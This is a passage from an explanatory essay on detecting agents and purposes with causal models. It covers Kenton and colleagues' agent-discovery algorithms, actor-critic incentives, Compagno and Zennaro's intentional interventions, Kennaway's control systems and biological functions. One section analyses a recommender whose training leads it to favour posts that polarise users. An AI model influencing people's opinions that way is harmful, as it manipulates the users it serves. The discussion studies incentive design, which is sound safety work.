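The arrows between the mouse's mechanisms run in the opposite direction to the arrows between its ordinary variables. The choice affects the position and the position affects the cheese, but the mechanisms of the cheese and the position both affect the policy. Kenton and colleagues connect this with *Saving Time* (2021), in which Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes agency as "time travel" because an agent allows the future to affect the past. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions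 and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequences cause the action.

Garrabrant's explanation does not require anything to travel backward in time, because an abstract model of the consequences comes before the action and the actual consequences come after it. Mechanism variables have a role similar to that of the abstract model. The arrow into the mouse's policy starts from the fact that the cheese is usually on the right, which is already true when the mouse chooses, rather than from the cheese it is about to find. This avoids the main objection to drawing an arrow from pleasure back to smoking.

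It also keeps cycles out of the ordinary variables, although mechanisms can still form cycles when two agents respond to each other's policies. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a standard game in which two people want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. The equations for their policies have three solutions: both choose opera, both choose football, or each chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. These are the game's Nash equilibria, in which neither person could do better by changing only their own policy. Because the game has several equilibria, a model with several solutions describes it accurately.

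Garrabrant doubts that ordinary causal graphs can represent abstract models properly. If one variable is a simplified version of another, we can calculate it from the detailed version, which suggests an arrow from the detailed version to the simplified one. But he wants the agent's simplified model of the consequences to come before the consequences. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible connection between the two approaches, in which mechanisms represent coarser information than ordinary variables do, such as where the cheese usually is rather than where it is today.

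### Three algorithms

Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms for moving between experimental results, graphs of mechanisms and influence diagrams.

**Algorithm 1** draws the graph of mechanisms from the results of interventions:

1. Choose two variables, W and V, and fix all the others by intervention.
2. Set W to different values. If this ever changes the probabilities for V, draw an arrow from W to V.
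3. Repeat this for every pair of variables, including the mechanisms.
4. Apply the two cutting tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the terminal edges.

Algorithm 2 turns this graph into an influence diagram. A terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ marks V as a decision and W as a utility. All other ordinary variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other variables. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so the algorithm identifies one agent that makes decision D for the sake of U.

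Algorithm 3 works in the other direction, letting a researcher work out which experimental results an influence diagram predicts. It adds a mechanism for every variable in the diagram, then uses a test based on Koller and Milch's work to find which mechanisms an agent would need to know about to choose the best policy. It draws an arrow from each of these mechanisms to the policy. An arrow is terminal if a directed path leads from the decision to the utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities.

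Algorithm 1 would need a lot of computation on a large system. In the comments on an AI Alignment Forum summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, Kenton (posting as zac_kenton, 2022) suggests that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow this way, but for each pair the algorithm as written may also have to try every combination of values for the other variables. Ten other variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations.

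### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system contains agents who are playing a game, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct influence diagram. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents. This excludes agents that share a utility and agents whose decisions do not affect their own utility. It also excludes a person who makes two unrelated decisions for unrelated ends, because no experiment of this type could show that one person made both.
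2. Every agent chooses the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenters do to the mechanisms. This excludes agents who make mistakes, act out of habit or do not find out about a change.
3. Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order. This excludes agents who change policy for no reason. A mouse that gets cheese everywhere might otherwise change direction on a whim and seem to be responding to the ice.
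4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. This excludes anything else that adapts for the sake of its effects.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. This excludes systems with mechanisms that nobody can change.

The main step of the proof combines these assumptions. Suppose a decision D affects one of the agent's utilities, U. The experimenters arrange the variables between D and U so that U is 1 if the agent chooses D = 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses 1. They then reverse the mechanism of U, so that U is 1 only if D = 0, and the agent switches to 0. The policy has responded to the mechanism of U, so the algorithm draws an arrow. If the experimenters now stop D from affecting anything, all policies are equally good and the agent has no reason to respond, so the arrow is terminal.

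The fourth assumption limits what the theorem shows. The proof starts with a system in which some variables really are decisions, and assumes that nothing else adapts in the same way. It therefore shows that experiments can find the agents in such a system, but not that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. The second claim comes from Kenton and colleagues' definition, which we have to judge by whether it gives sensible answers.

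The second assumption is very demanding. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, in almost all influence diagrams of a certain type, an agent's optimal policies under a wide range of interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects its utility. An agent that always adapts perfectly must therefore have learned, in effect, how its environment works. Someone who performs magical rites for their health does not meet this standard, because an agent who did would already know that the rites do nothing. Yet they might stop if the rites began to make them ill, which would be evidence that health was their purpose.

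Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the algorithms still find a decision. Experimenters must be able to change something that matters to the agent, and the agent must be able to respond. But the algorithms may then also mislabel other variables as decisions. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) republished as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more cautious than the original. It describes an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents" from a set of variables, under certain assumptions.

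### Agents that the algorithms miscount or miss

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate the first assumption. One is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly. The human knows these preferences, and the robot learns about them by watching the human. Both try to maximise the same utility. Algorithm 1 draws the correct graph of mechanisms, but terminal edges connect all the decisions to the same utility, so Algorithm 2 treats the human and the robot as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a later version might separate them by what each agent remembers when deciding.

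In the other example, one agent's decision has no effect on its own utility. Suppose Ann's choice affects Bill's income but not her own, while Bill's choice affects both their incomes. With Bill's policy fixed, nothing Ann does can change her income, so her policy does not respond to changes in how her income is determined. Algorithm 2 therefore wrongly labels her decision and her income as chance nodes.

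Ann could still influence her income if Bill adapts to her policy. For example, she might promise to help Bill if he helps her. In the graph of mechanisms, this influence runs from Ann's policy to Bill's policy, and then through Bill's choice to Ann's income. But the second and third assumptions require Ann to choose the best response to whatever policy Bill has, so she ignores this route. The algorithms could therefore miss the decisions of an agent that relies on threats and promises. Jørgensen and colleagues define an alternative, first-mover rationality, in which an agent chooses a policy expecting others to adapt to it.

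### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat will keep turning it on in the cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Together, the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt, so they count as an agent.

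This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, under which a thermostat intends a warm room because it turns the heater off when something else provides the warmth, but the two tests involve different changes. Turning the heater off in a warm room is part of the thermostat's existing policy, its rule for responding to temperature. Kenton and colleagues ask whether that rule would change if the heater worked differently.

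The same reasoning applies to many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, and its developers often freeze the policy before using it. A frozen policy will not change if its actions start to have different effects, but training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

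This makes the results harder to apply to a particular AI system. Retraining a system in a changed environment shows what the training process adapts to, but not what the original, frozen policy would do in a situation its training did not cover.

Some systems can also adapt after training. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people can teach a language model some things in a prompt. If a user explains that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, the model may stop using it, although its trained parameters have not changed. We could describe this as a change of policy, or we could say that the model has a single fixed policy for responding to prompts and treat the user's explanation as an observation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that many systems can be described either way, because whether a system adapts depends on which changes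 in its behaviour we count.

### An actor and a critic

Kenton and colleagues also use their method to correct an influence diagram of a common reinforcement learning design, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility increases as this prediction gets closer to the actual reward.

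In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether influence diagrams were reliable, because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system gave the wrong answer. The diagram treats only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its environment. Neither the state of the world nor the reward is then on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the path criterion implies no instrumental control incentive on either. But the system as a whole clearly tries to influence the world to get reward.

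Suppose action *a* brings a reward of 3 and action *b* brings a reward of 1. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor chooses *a*. If the environment changes so that *a* brings no reward, the critic lowers its prediction for *a* and the actor switches to *b*. But if experimenters hold the critic's predictions at 3 and 1, the actor continues to choose *a*. The environment's mechanism therefore affects the actor's policy only through the critic's policy, so the diagram has no direct arrow from the environment's mechanism to the actor's policy.

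Algorithm 2 correctly identifies two agents with different utilities. The path criterion applies only to diagrams with a single agent, so it should not have been used here. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a simpler diagram without the critic would also be accurate. That diagram has a single agent, whose actions affect the state of the world and thereby the reward, and it shows the expected incentives on both.

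Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that this simplification is valid. They used the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model faithfully represents a detailed one. Every intervention on a mechanism in the simple model must correspond to one in the detailed model, and the two models must predict the same results. The simple model of the actor and critic meets this standard, and in it they form a single agent that maximises reward, a goal that neither has individually.

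### The recommender again

Everitt and colleagues proposed to remove a recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Kenton and colleagues object that whether this works depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose apolitical posts get clicks with probability 0.4. Political posts polarised past users, who then clicked on them with probability 0.6. A model trained on these users' data predicts 0.6 for political posts, so the recommender chooses them. If the posts had not polarised anyone, past users might have clicked on them with probability 0.3, and the recommender would have chosen apolitical posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions, even though the influence diagram has no path from the current user's opinions to utility.

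The graph of mechanisms shows this dependence as an arrow from the mechanism of the influenced opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from the mechanism of the predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if no mechanisms other than policies have incoming arrows. They acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different way of predicting clicks, which would avoid the problem, but the influence diagram is the same in both cases.

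They also suggest that the recommender influences its users' opinions in a goal-directed way, but this is less clear. If the designers stopped updating the click predictions, the recommender would no longer respond to changes in how posts affect opinions. As with the thermostat, the adaptation belongs to a larger system, which here includes collecting data and retraining the model that predicts clicks.

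### Choosing the variables

Algorithm 2's labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. Its designer draws a blueprint, a manufacturer builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
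| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because it would have been different if people measured temperature on another scale. If the model leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the end for which the designer draws the blueprint. Similarly, a model of the mouse that leaves out the cheese would imply that the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake.

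Abel and colleagues cite this dependence as one of several reasons why agency is always relative to a frame, which includes the choice of variables, and they describe such choices as arbitrary. But we can learn more about the designer's ends from some thermometer models than from others. Adding correctness to the third model shows that the designer wanted the thermometer only as a means, whereas leaving correctness out does not show that the thermometer was an end. A terminal edge therefore identifies an end only among the variables in the model, and adding a variable further downstream may turn that end into a means.

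In the forum discussion, Kenton expects that simplifying a model will usually not affect whether it contains any agents, but may change how many there are and which variables are decisions or utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that partly supports this. If the detailed mechanisms behind a variable never respond to anything, the variable cannot become an agent in a simplified model, as long as the simplification preserves the information the variable depends on. The result applies only to what they call non-trivial agents. Without that restriction, anything would count as an agent with a constant utility, because every policy is optimal when all outcomes are equally good.

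They also tested whether countries can count as agents. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as an agent with its own utility. When countries used the median vote, the error was 89% lower than if they had assumed that pollution would stay the same. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher. Experiments can therefore test whether a group behaves like an agent, once the modeller has chosen the variables.

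Utility nodes create a further difficulty because the algorithms require experimenters to change nodes independently, and utility nodes can be logically connected. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent has a utility node, a high value for one implies a low value for the other, so experimenters cannot change the two independently. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining utilities as functions of ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles, instead of drawing them as nodes.

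### Does a reflex have a policy?

Ryan Carey, who worked on the earlier definitions of incentives, raised a more basic objection on the AI Alignment Forum. The method works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come with this division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than as a practical way to identify them.

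Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repeated situations provide a natural division. The paper gives the example of a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The program's choice and winnings in one round affect its policy in the next. If we remove the first round's choice and winnings from the graph, an arrow remains from the mechanism that determines the winnings to the program's later policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph with one mechanism for the choice and one for the winnings. This works well for behaviour that settles down over many rounds, but less well for decisions people make only once, or for someone who changes their policy after a single conversation.

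Everitt gave the same answer for reflexes and ants as for the thermostat. Everitt traced the spinal reflex to a "decision" by evolution, because evolution in another environment would have given people other reflexes. Everitt contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt had not yet worked out a definition, however.

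Everitt also said that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms existed. The actor-critic example supports this to some extent, because thinking through the experiments was enough to find the mistake in the diagram. But discovering an AI system's unknown goals would require carrying out the experiments, and each change to a mechanism might require retraining the system. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether researchers could discover agents from observations alone.

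## What traces does a purposeful agent leave in statistical data?

Kenton and colleagues find agents by changing how a system works and checking whether its policy adapts. Researchers often have only observational data, but Compagno and Zennaro argue that it can still contain evidence of a purpose. Suppose the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room but do not affect each other. They should then be uncorrelated. If the heater tends to be on in bad weather, someone may be watching the temperature and using the heater to keep the room warm.

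### The room with and without the agent

Compagno and Zennaro represent a purpose as a relation between two copies of a causal model. One copy describes what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and the other describes what happened after the agent did. They designed this to meet their seven requirements for a model of intention. Besides separating intended effects from other effects, avoiding cycles and working with undated data, a model should:

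1. start from a causal model that researchers can test without the agent, and that allows for different actions and aims
2. show which state of the world the agent responds to
3. show which state the agent aims for
4. account for data that the causal model alone cannot explain

They argue that three more familiar ways of representing an intention each fail at least one of these.

| Where the model puts the intention | Heater example | Main objection |
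|---|---|---|
| In a background variable | The heater is on at random, as often as the weather is bad | Nothing makes the heater come on during the right days |
| In an ordinary variable | Temperature → intention → heater | The heater affects the temperature, which completes a cycle |
| In a series of dated variables | Earlier temperature → intention → later heater | Researchers have to observe the room at several times |

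The second objection does not apply to influence diagrams, which they include in this group. A utility node has no arrow back to the decision, so an influence diagram has no cycle.

Their alternative is the intentional intervention. The agent controls a variable X, which affects a variable Y, and follows a rule f that sets X according to the value Y would have had without the agent. They write this as do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), and it takes two steps:

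1. Copy every variable and equation in the causal model, marking the new variables with a star. Both copies share the same background variables, with probabilities that fit the value Y = y.
2. In the starred copy, replace the equation for X⋆ with f(y).

The result is a structural final model. It looks like the twin graph for a counterfactual, in which researchers observe the first copy and imagine the second. Here they observe the second, starred copy, and the first is the world that the agent's action replaced. An arrow runs from Y to X⋆, and X⋆ affects Y⋆. Compagno and Zennaro prove that this never creates a cycle, because no arrow leads from the starred copy back to the first.

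They assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts before the background conditions change. If the sky cleared while someone was walking over to the heater, the two copies would need different values for the weather. They do not assume that the agent is rational, so the rule f can be a bad one. The utility-based definitions of intention, by contrast, require an agent that chooses well by its own standards.

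### Why the heater follows the weather

Let W be 1 in good weather and 0 in bad, let H be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and let the temperature be T = W + H, so that 0 is cold, 1 is warm and 2 is hot. Temperature is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. If the heater switches on and off at random, the weather gives no information about whether the heater is on.

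Suppose the heater stays off unless someone turns it on, and the person in the room wants to be warm. They turn it on in bad weather, when the room would otherwise be cold, and leave it off in good weather. The heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, although the causal graph has no arrow between the weather and the heater. The structural final model explains this with a path through the first copy. The weather determines how warm the room would have been, which determines what the person does.

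Compagno and Zennaro prove that researchers can detect an intentional intervention in this way when the agent controls one of the causes in a simple collider. They also describe two kinds of agent that create no dependence, so a missing dependence does not rule out an agent. One sets the heater at random, and the other does exactly what the system would have done anyway. They compare the second case to a puzzle about someone who lowers an arm as fast as an anaesthetised arm would fall.

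The pattern in the data also depends on what the agent wants. *Final models* (Compagno, 2023) adds an electricity bill that is high whenever the heater is on. The last four columns of the table show which combinations could occur under each aim.

| Weather | Heater | Room | Bill | Exactly warm | Never cold | Never hot | Low bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | Low | No | No | Yes | Yes |
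| Good | Off | Warm | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | On | Warm | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | On | Hot | High | No | Yes | No | No |

Each of the three aims that concern temperature makes the heater depend on the weather and leaves a different set of combinations in the data. Someone who cares only about a low bill keeps the heater off whatever the weather, so the two remain independent and the data are the same as a broken heater would produce.

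### Which effect keeps the smoker smoking?

Observation can reveal an agent's interest in temperature because the weather changes the temperature independently of the heater. The smoking puzzle has no variable like the weather. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, a structure called a fork, and the two effects always occur together.

Compagno and Zennaro propose an experiment in which researchers change the pleasure, let the smoker decide again, and see whether the amount of smoking changes. The researchers then do the same with the damage. If only the change in pleasure affects the amount, the smoker was responding to pleasure, whereas the perverse smoker would respond only to the change in damage. Compagno and Zennaro prove that this procedure identifies the relevant effect in a simple fork, provided that researchers know the causal graph and are right to treat smoking as an intentional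 action.

In the structural final model, the arrow into the smoker's action starts from pleasure in the first copy, which the smoker works out before acting. The experiment therefore needs a change that the smoker knows about beforehand, as with Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy interventions.

Chains are harder than forks. If smoking gives pleasure by raising nicotine levels, taking away the nicotine also takes away the pleasure, so the smoker would quit whether nicotine was a means or an end. Compagno considers this problem in the sport example, where weight loss leads to fitness and fitness to a longer life. To test whether people train in order to be fit, researchers have to rule out three other possibilities:

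- **Medals.** Ban the athletes from competitions and see whether they keep training.
- **A longer life.** Make them smoke, so that training no longer lengthens their lives.
- **Weight loss.** Researchers cannot prevent weight loss without also preventing fitness. They can instead prevent fitness alone, with a diet that contains no protein. If the athletes keep training, they were not doing it for fitness or for anything that fitness leads to.

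Compagno calls these changes "interference". Each must affect only one outcome, which is hard to arrange. For example, smoking would both shorten the athletes' lives and make them less fit, so if they stopped training, researchers could not tell which effect had led them to stop.

### Two simulations

Compagno and Zennaro tried both methods on simulated data. In the first simulation, the weather was good half the time, and without an agent the heater was on at random half the time. A standard test on 10,000 samples found no dependence between the weather and the heater. They then added an agent that turned the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and the test found a dependence. Their appendix lists the weather and the heater as independent in the graph of the structural final model, but this must be a mistake, since the path through the first copy connects them.

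The simulated agent leaves the room cold a quarter of the time. This happens when the weather is bad and the heater would have been on anyway. The room would have been warm, so the agent's rule turns the heater off. The rule can depend only on the temperature, so it cannot leave the heater as it is. The problem disappears if the heater is always off until someone turns it on.

In the second simulation, the agent smokes if pleasure in the first copy is above 1, which the equations imply happens about 60% of the time. Setting the damage to 0 doesn't change how often it smokes, while setting the pleasure to 0 stops the smoking completely. The experiment therefore correctly identifies pleasure as the effect for which the agent smokes.

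The experiment does not show that the agent wants that effect. If researchers set the pleasure to 2 instead, so that the agent would have it without smoking, this agent would smoke every time. Someone who smoked to get pleasure should stop, as Ward and colleagues' guarantee test assumes. Like a terminal edge, the experiment can also pick out lung damage for a smoker who dislikes it. Because Compagno and Zennaro allow any rule f, their method can find what an agent responds to without determining whether the agent is pursuing it, avoiding it or responding in some other way.

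### Other explanations for the same dependence

A correlation between the weather and the heater has several possible explanations that involve nobody watching the temperature:

- **A missing arrow.** The heater may have a sensor that switches it on when it rains.
- **A hidden common cause.** The heater may run on a timer that is set for winter, when the weather is also worse.
- **A selected sample.** Suppose the heater really does switch on at random, but the only records come from guests who reported that their room was warm. A room is warm if the weather is good and the heater is off, or if the weather is bad and the heater is on. In these records, the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, just as if someone had been controlling it.

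Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge the first possibility and say that researchers must choose between correcting the graph and inferring an agent. They exclude hidden common causes by assuming that the background variables are independent. The inference is therefore no stronger than the evidence for the original graph and for how the data were collected.

Researchers could test for a purpose by warming the room with an oven during bad weather. A heater controlled by a timer or a rain sensor would stay on, but a person who was heating the room for warmth would turn it off. Recording every day, including the cold and hot ones, would show whether the original sample had left out days because of their temperature.

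A thermostat would pass all these checks, because it also turns the heater off when the oven warms the room. Compagno concedes that researchers using the method must still decide for themselves whether anything counts as an action. The method therefore comes closer to detecting that something regulates the temperature than to detecting an agent, as Compagno and Zennaro describe it. Telling a person from a thermostat would require a further test, such as Kenton and colleagues' test with a rewired heater.

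### Regulation that hides correlations

Regulation can also remove correlations we would expect to find. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) studies control systems, which use energy to hold a variable near a set value despite outside disturbances. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls and the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature steady.

Kennaway's simplest model has two equations. P is the controlled variable, R is its set value, O is the controller's output and D is the disturbance:

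- Rate of change of O = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

For a heated room, P would be the temperature, O the heating and D the effect of the weather. The controller increases its output while P is too low and reduces it while P is too high. Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds with a constant R and set k to 100 so that the controller responded much faster than the disturbance varied.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
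|---|---|---|
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |

In these simulations, a correlation below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Directly linked variables therefore show no detectable correlation, while variables with no direct link are strongly correlated. By the equations, if the controller keeps P close to R, O must stay close to R − D, so the output moves opposite to the disturbance. The remaining variation in P is the controller's error, which has almost no correlation with the output or the disturbance.

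Many methods for inferring a causal graph from observations assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph requires it. This assumption is usually defended on the grounds that two causal influences would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence, but in a control system the controller's purpose is to cancel the disturbance. Neither more data nor small changes to the controller will restore the missing correlations. A standard method applied to Kennaway's data would connect the output to the disturbance and leave out the controlled variable, which explains the other two.

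Measuring more variables may not help much. The output and the disturbance together determine P exactly, but when Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation between P and the sum of the output and the measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13.

A serious difficulty in detecting agents from observations is that an agent's control can hide how the system works without it. Compagno and Zennaro's method compares the data with the causal graph of the system without an agent. But if someone has always kept a room at the same temperature, the records contain no sign that either the weather or the heater affects it. Researchers then have to get the graph from somewhere else, such as physics, records from an empty house or an experiment.

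Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, show how experiments can recover such hidden arrows. They argue that control systems make cancelled influences very likely in practice. In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B. If the two influences cancel, suppressing A changes B but leaves C unchanged. If researchers then hold B fixed and suppress A again, C changes. Similarly, disconnecting the heater would let the room temperature follow the weather. The paper's method assumes only that an intervention changes any effect it reaches by a single path, as A reaches B.

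Mazaheri and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes, so their results do not directly cover the feedback loop in Kennaway's model. Their method also looks for ordinary causal arrows. If experimenters could change the weather, they would find that the heater responds and draw an arrow from the weather to the heater, but they would not learn that the purpose of the heating is to keep the room warm.

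### Disturbing the end to find the agent

Kennaway points out that the controller in the simulation senses only P and R. It does not measure the disturbance, and it has no model of how its output affects the room. Compagno and Zennaro's agent has the whole causal graph and computes what would happen without its help. Both can produce the same dependence between the heating and the weather, so this dependence is not evidence that the agent has a model of the room.

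But the odd correlations can help researchers find a control system. Kennaway describes William Powers's method, called the test for the controlled variable. Researchers apply a disturbance that should change some variable. If the variable hardly moves, something may be regulating it, and anything that changes to oppose the disturbance may be the regulator's output. The disturbance must be weak and slow enough for the regulator to counteract, because researchers can't tell what a regulator was controlling once it is overwhelmed.

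An online demonstration, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, uses this method to identify which of three characters on a screen a user is moving on purpose. The program disturbs each character differently and calculates how closely its movements match that disturbance. The user has to counteract the disturbance to the chosen character, which weakens the match. In *Detection of Intention*, three cars follow a red car, but only one does so deliberately. Users can identify it by changing the red car's path and seeing which follower changes course.

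Identifying what a system regulates can take further work. In one of Kennaway's examples, someone puts a candle next to a thermostat and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a way the furnace could sense candles. The thermostat was regulating the temperature at its own sensor, and this had kept the room warm only because the sensor and the room were usually at the same temperature.

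## Can a causal graph say what a heart is for?

A thermostat's manufacturer can tell us what it is supposed to regulate, but a heart has no manufacturer. A heart's beat pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, so its causal graph is a fork like the one for smoking:

- Beat → blood flow
- Beat → sound

A part's function is what it is for, as opposed to whatever else it does. Biologists agree that the heart's function is to pump blood and that the sound it makes is a side effect. In the smoking puzzle, the two effects differed in whether the smoker wanted them. Hearts didn't arise because anyone wanted them, so philosophers have tried to distinguish function from side effect by why animals have hearts, by what hearts contribute to the rest of the body, or by both.

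### Is the heart there because it pumps?

In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that blood flow is the heart's function because it provides conditions the body needs to work properly. He also hoped this would explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, reviews why the explanation fails. A working body needs something to circulate its blood, but surgeons can use an artificial pump instead of a heart. Even without surgery, a part may be dispensable. The left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although the right kidney could normally do this alone.

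A deeper problem is that the flow of blood comes after the heart and seems unable to explain it, though we may be able to infer a heart from the flow. Similarly, we can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall.

Larry Wright's 1973 article on functions, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the debate, accepted this kind of explanation and built a definition on it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, quote a later version. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. As a graph, this is a loop:

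Heart → blood flow → heart

Hearts are not there because of the sound they make, so the sound is not a function. But if we apply the definition to one heart at a time, a heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as a function, since its being there does not result in blood flow. Its not pumping therefore does not count as a failure to perform its function. The definition can also count a lucky accident as a function. If a doctor hears an odd heartbeat and saves the patient, that heart is still there because of the sound it made.

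The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a more striking counterexample in 1976. A hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, so releasing gas is the leak's function according to Wright's definition.

### Selected effects

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and other philosophers kept Wright's idea but divided the loop between generations. On their view, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier examples of it. Roughly, the graph becomes:

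Ancestor's heart → ancestor's blood flow → ancestor's offspring → descendant's heart

Every arrow runs forward in time, so the descendant's own blood flow has no place in the explanation of its heart. This makes malfunction simple to explain. A heart that has never pumped properly still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that spread by pumping. The diagnosis that saved a patient is an accidental effect of the heart, because doctors' diagnoses are not why hearts became common. Justin Garson has since extended the theory to selection within a single body, for example when some connections between brain cells survive and others disappear.

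The sound a heart makes is hard to exclude as one of its functions. Ancestors with beating hearts made the sound as regularly as they pumped blood, and they left more offspring than they would have without hearts. These facts alone do not explain why natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the sound.

### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* objects from selection *for* properties. His example is a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Partitions across the tube have holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. All the smallest balls are green, and no others are. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. In the same way, hearts that thump were selected,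 but they were selected for pumping.

This is the side-effect problem again, without an agent. A list of the balls at the bottom doesn't show whether size or colour got them there. To find out, we could paint a large ball green and a small one red, then shake the tube. For hearts, we would compare animals with silent hearts that pump and animals with noisy hearts that don't pump. Nobody can do this with extinct ancestors, but physiologists know enough about what keeps animals alive to predict the result.

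Selection is easier to interpret than the smokers' behaviour in one respect. The missing fact about hearts is whether their sound affected survival and reproduction, rather than what anybody wanted, and an ordinary causal arrow can represent that. Selection also has no counterpart to the tactical bomber, who knows civilian deaths will help but does not fly for that reason. If the sound had helped ancestors a little, perhaps by soothing their young, hearts would have spread partly because of it.

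As with incentives, the arrow alone is not enough, because it may represent an effect that reduces reproduction. A beating heart uses energy, which leaves less for raising offspring, but hearts spread despite this. An effect was selected for only if it increased reproduction.

### Where selection enters the graph

Biologists usually describe selection with equations, and philosophers have argued about whether the equations describe causes or merely patterns. *Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics* (Otsuka, 2014) builds causal models of selection and reproduction that underlie the standard equations. In the simplest graph, an animal's genes affect a trait, the trait affects how many offspring the animal has, and the offspring inherit the genes.

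The breeder's equation shows why the graph matters. It predicts the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

Change = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between a trait's average among parents and its average in the whole population. Suppose hearts in some species pump 5 litres of blood a minute on average, while the animals that become parents average 5.5. If heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 litres more, or 5.2. Now suppose instead that some animals eat better, which gives them both stronger hearts and more offspring, and that heart strength itself has no effect on reproduction. The parents could still average 5.5, but their offspring would average only 5, because they do not inherit the better diet. This calculation gives the right answer only if the trait itself influences reproduction.

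Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution*, draw a graph for a whole line of descent. Each generation has its own copy of every trait, a hidden heritable factor behind each trait, and a variable S that is 1 if the individual has offspring. The arrows are:

- Heritable factor → trait
- Trait → other traits in the same individual
- Trait → S
- Heritable factor → the same factor in the next generation

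No arrow leaves S. Every ancestor of an animal alive today had offspring, so the model describes living animals by conditioning on S = 1 in every earlier generation. This conditioning is how the model represents selection.

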